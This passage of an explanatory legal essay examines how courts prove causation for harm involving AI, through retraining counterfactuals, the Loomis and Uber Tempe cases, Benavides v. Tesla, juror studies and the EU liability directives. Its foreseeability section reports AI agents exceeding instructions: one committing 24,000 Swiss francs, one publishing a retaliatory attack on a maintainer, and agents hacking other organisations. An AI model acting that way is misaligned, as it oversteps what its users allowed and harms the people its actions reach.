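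The twin is most convincing if the expert can first reproduce the deployed model exactly from the faulty files, and if several reasonable corrections all give the same answer. If the answer changes with small details of the correction, the twin is little better than one more random draw, and the court would do better to rely on the percentages. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) similarly treats training data in general as determining a distribution of models, because retraining on identical data usually gives a different model. It measures how removing an example would change that distribution.

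### Statistics about other models

The developer could object that the percentages are bare statistical evidence. They show how often other models refuse the applicant, but not whether the faulty files made the difference in the model that actually refused the loan. If 100 refused applicants each prove a 62.5 per cent probability that the faulty files made the difference, all 100 win, although 37 or 38 of them would have been refused anyway. If the probability is 45 per cent, all 100 lose, although the faulty files caused 45 of the refusals.

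Sarvet and Stensrud discuss a reading of American medical malpractice law that requires certainty about but-for causation: a doctor is liable only if it is certain that the patient would suffer the bad outcome with the treatment and avoid it without the treatment. This is far stricter than the ordinary civil standard, and almost no claim about a model whose training involves randomness could meet it.

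Courts have had to deal with the same problem in cases about toxic exposure. A worker who develops cancer after breathing in a chemical often can't show that the chemical caused it, because people who were never exposed get the same cancer. Epidemiologists can compare the two groups. The relative risk (RR) is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, and the lower bound on PN can be written as

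PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR

According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility. If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 means that PN is above one half. Tian and Pearl consider the practice conservative, because the true probability may be higher. In the loan example, the relative risk is 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, so the applicant would meet the criterion.

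Her evidence is better controlled than the worker's. The expert ran every model on her record and chose which models were trained on the faulty files, whereas exposed and unexposed workers may also differ in age or smoking habits. But courts accept group figures about chemicals partly because no better evidence exists. If the developer still has the seed and the files, a judge could reasonably ask why nobody has used them to retrain the model without the fault.

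A relative risk below 2 doesn't prove the defendant's case. Tian and Pearl invent a drug trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the lower bound on PN is only 12.5 per cent. Among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users died. If both sets of patients come from the same population, and ignoring sampling error, the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000 implies that 28 of these 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the drug killed both of the users who died.

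## When a person acts on the output: State v. Loomis and two fatal car crashes

Retraining a model can show what a careful developer's model would have output. In the loan example, that was enough to show whether the applicant would have got the money, because the lender followed the model automatically. Often, though, the harm depends partly on how a person responds to the output. A judge reads a risk score before passing sentence, or a driver has to take the wheel when the software fails. The claimant must then show what that person would have done if the output had been different.

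### A prison sentence and three bars on a chart

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a person with a similar group. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

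The prosecutor asked the judge to use the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his constitutional right to due process, or fair legal procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

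Loomis complained that he couldn't check how COMPAS worked, because its developer, Northpointe, treats the weights as a trade secret. He could see and check the answers to 21 questions about his record, including twelve earlier arrests, but he couldn't find out what his scores would have been with different answers. He also objected that COMPAS took sex into account. Loomis said that it treated sex as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Nobody in the case could test how sex affected his scores by changing that field and running the program again.

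The sentencing judge offered a different counterfactual at a later hearing. He said he had used the scores to corroborate his own assessment, and that without them the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the scores had not been determinative. Loomis's lawyer didn't argue that the judge's other reasons were too weak to support the sentence.

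### Reliance as the but-for question

Binkyte and colleagues see this case as part of a wider shift. They argue that in an ordinary dispute, a court removes a fact such as age or address and asks whether the outcome would change. When the dispute is over AI, the question becomes whether the human would have made the same decision without the AI.

The judgment partly supports this, since the justices gave a lot of weight to the sentencing judge's assurance. But they asked whether the scores had been determinative and whether Loomis had proved that the judge actually relied on sex, rather than replacing one but-for question with another. They also considered sex as an input to COMPAS, holding that its use made the tool more accurate.

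The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed studies on both sides and said in a footnote that it was in no position to judge their scientific reliability. It ordered that future reports warn judges about COMPAS's secrecy, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin, and research questioning whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk. Binkyte and colleagues are less convincing on how the court treated this evidence. They write that the court made up for COMPAS's secrecy by turning to general expertise, and that courts would presume a system's decisions unbiased if most experts thought it performed well.

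Asking about reliance suits Loomis's complaint that the judge should not have considered the scores at all. On that complaint, lawful conduct meant sentencing him without them. A sentencing without scores would be the wrong comparison if, for example, a clerk had recorded twelve arrests instead of two. Lawful conduct would then mean a report with the correct scores, which might have been low. A judge who would have imposed the same sentence with no score might still have granted probation after seeing a low one.

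In that situation the offender has to prove two links. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the correct record would have produced a low score, and a 60 per cent chance that a low score would have led to probation. If he could not have got probation without a low score, his overall chance of getting it was 42 per cent, which is less likely than not even though each link is more likely than not. A counterfactual explanation of the score helps him prove only the link between the record and the score.

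Grozdanovski argues in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* that a fair trial over harm from AI requires an explanation of how the system reached its decision, as well as evidence that the defendant complied with technical standards. Such an explanation might have exposed a fault in Loomis's scores, but it could not have shown whether the judge would have changed the sentence.

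The only direct evidence that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the COMPAS scores was the judge's own word, which he gave when Loomis was asking him to undo his decision. He may have been right. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so without the scores he would still have had most of the same facts. This makes the sentence look overdetermined, like the refusal based on five warning flags. But he couldn't easily know how much the three high scores had influenced him. An experiment that gave the same file to other judges, with and without the scores, would be better evidence.

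Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The distinction is hard to apply. If considering a score never changes a sentence, there is little point in doing it, and if it sometimes does, those sentences depend on the score. (In SCHUFA, the EU's judges had a related problem and asked whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score.)

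### The last six seconds in Tempe

Unlike in Loomis's case, where a person acted on the output, the person in the next case was there to correct it and failed to act. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

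| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
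| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer round her; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | None recorded | Operator takes control at 39 mph |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. A steady label might not have helped, because the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

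Uber suppressed the braking deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software waited one second without alerting the operator. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent a collision after that, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

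Based on a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared at once, it would have reached her at about 17 mph instead of 39. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit in place the car would still have been going about 35 mph.

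### What might have saved Herzberg

| Change | Likely result | Whose conduct it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The software labels her a pedestrian throughout | It might have predicted her path and braked in time | Nobody's, taken alone |
| The operator watches the road | She would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact | The operator's |
| Uber keeps a second operator in the car | Somebody else might have seen Herzberg | Uber's |
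| Uber regularly checks its videos of operators | It might have noticed distracted operators and stopped them | Uber's |
| Uber leaves Volvo's own emergency braking switched on | The car would have had another safeguard | Uber's |

The change in the first row is an input counterfactual because one part of the software produced the label and another part used it to predict her path. A correct label at a single moment would probably not have prevented the crash. Away from a crosswalk, the software might predict that a pedestrian would cross, but only from the movement it had observed since her label last changed. The car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, so the software had to predict her path correctly at least 2.2 seconds before impact.

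Even if the right label would have saved her, that doesn't show that anyone was careless. The system was experimental, and Uber expected it to make mistakes. The NTSB considered the danger of those mistakes to depend on what other safeguards were in place to catch them.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the agency its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This shows that better software was possible by 2019. Uber's claim becomes a conduct counterfactual only if a careful company would have had that software by March 2018, or would have stayed off public roads until it did.

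The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. Police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked that hard would have needed about 52 metres to stop, so the operator had to notice Herzberg about 2.7 seconds before impact to stop in time. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would likely have had enough time "to avoid the crash or mitigate the impact". A court would need to distinguish avoiding the crash from mitigating it, because a slower impact might still have killed Herzberg.

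The case against Uber depends more on how people would have behaved. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the footage. To show that this failure to check caused the death, a claimant would need evidence that regular checks would have caught this operator using her phone on earlier trips, and that Uber would then have made her stop or replaced her.

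The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the "probable cause". It listed Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign fault or liability, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

### Probation in Arizona and a verdict in Miami

Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The offence doesn't require proof of actual harm, so nobody had to prove that Herzberg would have lived if Vasquez had watched the road. Uber settled with members of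 Herzberg's family, so no civil jury considered the question either.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury did decide who was responsible for a death. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that he had been pressing the accelerator. The claimants argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not properly warned drivers of its limits.

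In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

The percentages compare how far McGee and Tesla were each at fault, so the 33 per cent is not the probability that Tesla caused the death. Both defendants' conduct can be a but-for cause of the whole harm. McGee would probably have stopped if he had been looking, and the claimants argued that a better-designed car would have kept his attention or not allowed Autopilot on that road.

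### Applying proximate cause to the two crashes

If a court accepts that Uber's or Tesla's conduct was a but-for cause, it still has to consider proximate cause. The company could argue that the person at the wheel broke the chain of causation, but under the usual rule, ordinary carelessness by someone else doesn't break it. The argument against both companies is stronger still because each relied on a human to watch a machine that did most of the driving, and people in that position tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber required its operators to monitor the road and keep their hands near the wheel, so it knew what could happen if they didn't.

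Herzberg's decision to cross there doesn't break the chain of causation either. People often cross roads where they shouldn't, and Uber's software had a way to predict it. The brick paving on the central reservation also looked like a path. Her conduct could still reduce the compensation in a state that compares the victim's fault with the defendant's.

The harm also has to fall within the scope of the risk that made the conduct careless. Testing a car with one unsupervised operator is careless because the car may hit someone whom the software fails to identify and the operator fails to see in time, which is what happened to Herzberg. Similarly, one of the main risks of a system like Autopilot is that a driver will look for his phone while the car steers itself.

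An input counterfactual, such as changing "bicycle" to "pedestrian" and rerunning the software, shows how the car would have responded. It doesn't show what Uber could have foreseen, which dangers a second operator was there to prevent, or whether Vasquez's distraction was independent of Uber's choices. A rerun can still be indirect evidence of foreseeability. If Uber had run the same test before the crash and seen the label keep changing, it could hardly have claimed that the failure was unforeseeable.

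### Can anyone foresee a learned model's mistake?

Learned models often fail in ways nobody predicted. A developer can't predict which false statement a language model will produce, and a user can't foresee every step an AI agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that if neither the developer nor the user can foresee how the harm will happen, proximate cause becomes a fiction that courts apply afterward.

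The legal scholar Anat Lior, whom Yao cites, thinks courts can solve this by asking only whether the general type of failure was foreseeable. Alignment failures, in which an AI system does something its makers or users did not want, are foreseeable as a class even if no single failure is. This fits *Regina v A*, where it was enough that some vehicle might foreseeably hit the parked car. Yao accepts that general foreseeability can help establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't settle how a court should divide fault between the user and the developer.

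Another difficulty with Lior's approach is that if it is enough to foresee that a model will make some mistake, every mistake is foreseeable and the requirement no longer limits liability. A court needs a description of the mistake specific enough to suggest a precaution, such as "the software may not recognise someone crossing away from a crosswalk". That description covers Herzberg's death without mentioning her bicycle or the changing labels.

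Two of Yao's examples are harder. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. An agent that can make commitments may well exceed its instructions, so a spending limit would have been an obvious precaution. In the other, a software maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had reportedly allowed it to blog and had not read the post. Damage to someone's reputation is a familiar risk of publishing without an editor, though few people would have predicted that an agent would retaliate for rejected code.

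Harm also becomes more foreseeable as incidents become public. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) mention that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems in 2026. A developer whose agent does the same next year will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't rely on the system's autonomous operation alone as a defence, as Yao explains. A company therefore can't treat its own software as an independent third party whose act breaks the chain of causation.

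However, the law does not presume causation. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, or other people's fault. If the Tempe crash had happened in California under this law, Uber could not have defended itself by saying that the car acted autonomously when it failed to brake. Uber could still have blamed Vasquez, or argued that Herzberg would have died even with a second operator in the car.

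### How lay people assign cause and fault

Jurors have to apply these rules, and recent experiments suggest that many people regard an AI system as a cause separate from the people behind it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants, 50 in one and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it chooses to do so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42, and they rated blame at 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

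When the user also told the AI to hack the accounts, the ratings reversed, to 82 for the user and 62 for the AI. Yet participants thought the theft would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, so if they had applied only the but-for test, they should have rated the two about equally. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people assign a larger causal role to whoever seems to have acted freely. In another study, a human did the hacking on an AI's instructions, and participants rated the human as the greater cause whether or not the AI had specified the method.

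Adding a developer that had skipped security tests significantly lowered the ratings for the user but left those for the AI largely unchanged. This could matter in a case like *Benavides*, where each defendant benefits if the jury focuses on the other. But the participants rated each party separately, whereas a jury's shares must add up to 100 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four stories about harm from generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or an agent that deleted business data. The participants first learned simplified versions of the legal tests, including but-for causation, and then divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the study's checks, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some of the fault to the AI system in at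 least one story. Whether participants did so had little to do with how far they thought the AI they used every day could plan or feel.

The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again. One participant had originally given the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. The new division gave the victim 25 per cent, the company 30 and the user 45, although the company would have had 55 per cent if it had taken over the AI's share. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, the most the victim could recover for a $100,000 loss would fall from $90,000 to $75,000.

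Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73 per cent) shifted at least part of its share to the victim or the user. The baseline for that figure is that the company should have taken the AI's whole share. If the baseline is instead that everyone's share grows in proportion, only 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent) moved extra fault to the victim or the user. The lower figure is better evidence of a real change of mind, because the remaining shares had to rise to total 100 per cent once the AI was removed.

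The participants read short stories online individually, whereas a real jury hears evidence and discusses it. Even so, verdict forms don't list the AI system, so a juror who blames it has to assign its share of the fault to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly. The victim could then recover full compensation from any one of them, however the jury divided the fault among them. That would protect her if the AI's share went to a user with no money, but not if the jury added it to her own share.

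## European liability law: presuming the cause and ordering disclosure

Rerunning or retraining a model can help prove cause, but the defendant usually holds the model, the training files and the logs. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two laws to deal with this, but only the new Product Liability Directive was adopted. It helps people sue the manufacturer of a defective product, now including software, without proving fault. The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue anyone whose fault had led an AI system to cause harm. Both texts provide for courts to order disclosure of evidence and to presume a causal link, which means treating it as proved unless the defendant disproves it.

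### Article 4 of the AI Liability Directive

The proposal split causation into two links, one from the defendant's fault to the AI system's output and one from the output to the damage. For the lender whose developer trained a model on faulty files, the first link runs from the files to the refusal, and the second from the refusal to the applicant's loss. Article 4 told courts to presume the first link if three conditions were met:

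1. The defendant breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach influenced the output.
3. The output gave rise to the damage.

The claimant had to prove the first and third conditions, although a court would presume a breach if the defendant ignored an order to disclose evidence about it. The first condition resembles the scope-of-risk part of proximate cause. For example, a company that fails to file documents with a regulator has broken a rule that does not exist to prevent physical injury. The Commission illustrated the second condition with someone who uses a system outside its permitted area of operation and causes damage there.

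A claim against the provider of a high-risk system also had to concern one of five breaches of the AI Act, such as using training data of inadequate quality. The provider could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself, which gave providers a reason to keep good records. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court thought the causal link would be excessively difficult to prove.

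The loan applicant might have benefited, since credit scoring is generally high-risk and her complaint is about training data. She would still have had to convince the court that the data-quality rules are meant to protect borrowers from this kind of loss, and that national law allows compensation for it. If she had succeeded, the lender would have needed to retrain the model to show that the faulty files made no difference.

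Under the proposal's preamble, a defendant could rebut the presumption "in particular" by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. Taken literally, this is harder than showing that the damage would have happened anyway. If 60 per cent of models trained on corrected files also produced a refusal for the applicant, the faulty files probably made no difference, but they could have caused the refusal. Article 4 itself mentions only a right to rebut, so courts might have accepted weaker evidence.

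The proposal excluded cases in which the AI system only gave advice and a human made the decision. The Commission thought causation was no harder to prove in these cases than in cases without AI. Loomis's case suggests otherwise, since his only evidence of how the risk scores had affected his sentence was the judge's own account. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that courts could have borrowed from *SCHUFA* to narrow the exclusion, so that it did not apply when the human had relied heavily on the system's output.

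### Why the Commission withdrew it

In February 2025 the Commission announced it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" in the coming year (Euronews, 2025). That May, the European Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025.

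IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. Her argument was reasonable, because the directive left the definitions of fault and damage and the standard of proof to national law, and let countries adopt rules more favourable to claimants. But withdrawing it doesn't make national laws more alike. The Commission warned in 2022 that without EU action, at least some countries would probably adapt their laws separately.

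### Which products and which losses

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still applies to older products. However, according to the preamble (Council of the EU, 2024), a substantial change through a software update or an AI system's continued learning counts as a new release, so a product first sold in 2025 can later come under the new rules. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

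EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. An injured person generally can't rely on a directive itself to sue a private company. If her country misses the deadline, she has to rely on its existing law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. According to the preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, so a refused loan or a rejected job application doesn't qualify. A borrower who became clinically depressed after a refusal would have suffered a recognised kind of damage, but she would also have to show that the credit model lacked the safety the public is entitled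 to expect. That would be difficult, because people don't normally rely on a credit model to protect their health.

For purely financial loss, she would have to rely on ordinary national law or Article 82 of the GDPR. According to Verfassungsblog, victims lost more than businesses when the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive.

### An overdose from an insulin app

Suppose a company releases an app in 2027 that uses a learned model to recommend insulin doses. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much can be dangerous. A woman with diabetes enters a meal of 70 grams of carbohydrate, and the app recommends 9 units. She injects them, loses consciousness and spends a week in hospital. She alleges that the model recommends too much insulin because the company trained it on readings from a faulty sensor.

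Article 10(1) requires her to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Liability is strict, so the court compares the app with the same app without the defect, not with what a careful company would have done. It also doesn't matter that nobody foresaw this particular recommendation, because the preamble says that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The company could escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but this defence is unlikely to succeed for a faulty sensor.

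Suppose her experts think there is a 70 per cent chance that a sound model would have recommended a lower dose, and an 80 per cent chance that the lower dose would have kept her out of hospital. Multiplying these gives a 56 per cent chance that she would have escaped injury without the defect. That is enough in Ireland, where a civil claim need only be more likely true than not, but many European courts require a high degree of probability.

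Under Article 10(3), once she has established the defect, the court must presume that it caused her injury if the injury is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". One would expect an app that recommends too much insulin to cause dangerously low blood sugar, so she doesn't need the 56 per cent figure. The presumption covers every step from the defect to the injury, whereas under the AI Liability Directive she would still have had to prove that the dose injured her.

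If she can't prove the defect, Article 10(2) requires the court to presume it when the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or when the app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Such rules include requirements to keep logs. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. A recommendation of 90 units would probably count as an obvious malfunction, but 9 units might not, because that dose could be right for a large meal.

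A learned model can be so complex that a claimant can't prove her case even after the company discloses everything. Under Article 10(4), the court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if she faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them and shows that they are likely. She has to argue that the difficulties exist, but she doesn't have to prove them or explain how the model works.

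The directive doesn't define "likely". In a country that normally requires a high degree of probability, 56 per cent might now be enough. In Ireland, Article 10(4) would add little unless the courts took "likely" to include chances below 50 per cent.

### Rebutting the presumption with a counterfactual explanation

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose it points out that her meal contained only 40 grams of carbohydrate, and that if she had entered 40 instead of 70, the app would have recommended a safe dose of 5 units. It also retrains the model without the faulty readings and reports these doses:

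| | 70 grams entered | 40 grams entered |
|---|---|---|
| Model as sold | 9 units | 5 units |
| Model retrained without the faulty readings | 7 units | 4 units |

The counterfactual explanation compares the two doses in the first row. It shows that her mistake was a but-for cause of the 9 units, but the defect may have been one as well. To disprove the causal link, the company has to keep her entry at 70 grams and compare the 9 units with the 7 that a sound model would have recommended. If only a dose above 8 units would have put her in hospital, she would have been safe with the sound model, and the defect caused her injury. If any dose above 6 units would have done so, the company has rebutted the presumption. The explanation about the 40 grams is true in both cases, so it cannot rebut the presumption on its own.

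That explanation may still reduce what the company pays, because Article 13 lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. She could reply that people often mistype numbers, and that an app that accepts a wrong entry without a warning is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect. Someone else's fault doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. Under this rule, the 67 per cent of the fault that the jury in *Benavides* assigned to the driver would not have reduced what the victims could recover from Tesla.

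To challenge the figure of 7 units, she needs the training data and code, the log of her entry, and the version of the model that made the recommendation. Her expert can then check whether the company removed all the faulty readings, and whether it retrained the model once or many times. Suppose a dose above 8 units is harmful, and 55 of 100 retrained models recommend such a dose. She would lose without a presumption, because a sound model would probably have harmed her too. The presumption requires the company to prove that a sound model would have harmed her, and 55 per cent may not be enough in a country that requires a high degree of probability.

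### Getting hold of the evidence

Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has sued and presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.

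According to the preamble, the company may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. It is less clear that a court could make the company retrain its model, because retraining produces new evidence. The court might instead order the company to hand over the data and code, but the claimant would then have to pay for an expert and the computing power.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found that similar obstacles often decide cases before trial. They examined 24 proceedings, mostly in the United States, in which a party had requested the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. In one, the court thought published descriptions of the method were enough, but descriptions can omit important details. An audit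 of the source code of FST, a similar program, found that it excluded some DNA data in a way that later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The documentation had not revealed this, and the code was available only because a court had ordered its disclosure.

Cen and colleagues describe a Catch-22 in which a claimant can't justify her request for evidence without already having that evidence. The Product Liability Directive eases this problem by requiring only that her claim be plausible. If the company then withholds relevant evidence, its product is presumed defective.

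They propose a three-part test for judges deciding pre-trial disputes over access. The test draws on the existing legal concepts of relevance, proportionality and necessity, and uses what the claimant has to prove as a baseline for how much access she should get. They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a company that wants to keep its model's internals secret might instead let the claimant's expert send inputs to the model and see the user logs, provided the expert has enough computing power.

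In the insulin case, such an expert could check the first row of the table by entering different meals into the app. Checking the second row would require the training data and code, or permission to supervise the company's retraining, because the app doesn't contain the retrained model.

### Explanations for the people in the case

Grozdanovski reads both directives as focusing the dispute on whether the defendant complied with technical standards, when the parties need to know why the system produced this output and why somebody relied on it. He advises the EU to "presume less, prove more". He was writing about the drafts, before the Product Liability Directive was finalised.

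One of Grozdanovski's examples comes from Arkansas, where a state agency used an algorithm to allocate hours of home care to people with serious disabilities. Nurses assessed each person with 286 questions, and the algorithm then assigned the person to one of 23 tiers. The nurses could not change the assignment. Some people went without food or lay in soiled clothes. Grozdanovski points out that nobody in the case felt the need to discuss whether the software met technical standards. The trouble came from the agency's decision to make the software's results binding.

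He is right that proof of compliance doesn't show what caused a harm. But the final Product Liability Directive allows more use of other evidence than his criticism suggests. A claimant can prove a defect by showing that a product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, even if it met every technical standard. The "relevant evidence" she can request could include records of how the model produced a particular output.

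Grozdanovski also worried that defendants who didn't understand their own systems would be unable to defend themselves. Article 9 now lets a defendant request evidence from the claimant. The insulin company could use it to find out what the woman ate. If the company had built its app on another firm's model, though, Article 9 wouldn't help it get that firm's training data, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

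### Wagner's hope for causal AI

Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, is more optimistic about proving cause. He hopes that software will learn to distinguish causes from correlations in large existing datasets, and so help courts to "see" factual cause. For example, ice cream sales and crime rise together only because warm weather increases both. Researchers can represent such relationships in a structural causal model and estimate the effect of a change without running an experiment.

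Wagner expects the new methods to help mainly in predicting whether a type of product causes a type of harm. He thinks they will help less with the but-for test, which concerns a single past event. People also have to build the causal models, or at least supervise the software that does, and they can make mistakes. A factor missing from the data may explain the whole pattern. People who buy the insulin app, for example, may already have unusually unstable blood sugar, so they would go to hospital more often than other patients even if the app worked perfectly. Wagner leaves out proximate cause because he regards it as a normative question.

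Article 10(3) gives general evidence of this kind more weight, because the court has to decide whether a type of damage is typical of a type of defect. An analysis of hospital records could therefore help establish the presumption even if it couldn't show what had happened to one patient. But an expert can test directly how the defect affected the app's recommendations by retraining the model, without having to infer causes from existing records.

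### Liability for harm the defect did not cause

The main objection to presumptions is that a company may pay for harm it did not cause. Grozdanovski thinks that inferring a defect from a refusal to disclose is like inferring an eating disorder from a skipped lunch. A company might refuse only to protect trade secrets or other patients' data. But according to the preamble, the presumption is meant to give companies a reason to disclose, so it doesn't depend on refusal being good evidence of a defect. Courts also have ways to protect confidential material. A company that lost its files through no fault of its own has a stronger complaint, because it cannot disclose them.

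The problem remains even when everyone cooperates. Suppose 1,000 users of the insulin app go to hospital with low blood sugar in one year, and the defect caused 400 of the injuries, but nobody can tell which. Without a presumption, all 1,000 would normally lose, like the refused borrowers with a 45 per cent probability. If the presumption in Article 10(3) applies to each claim and the company can't rebut it, the company pays all 1,000 users, including the 600 who would have gone to hospital anyway. Paying each user 40 per cent of her loss would make the total about right, but the directive doesn't provide for that.

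A company that kept its logs could run each user's entries through a corrected model. If the corrected model recommends the same dose for a user as the original did, the defect probably didn't cause her injury, and the company has a good chance of rebutting the presumption in her case.
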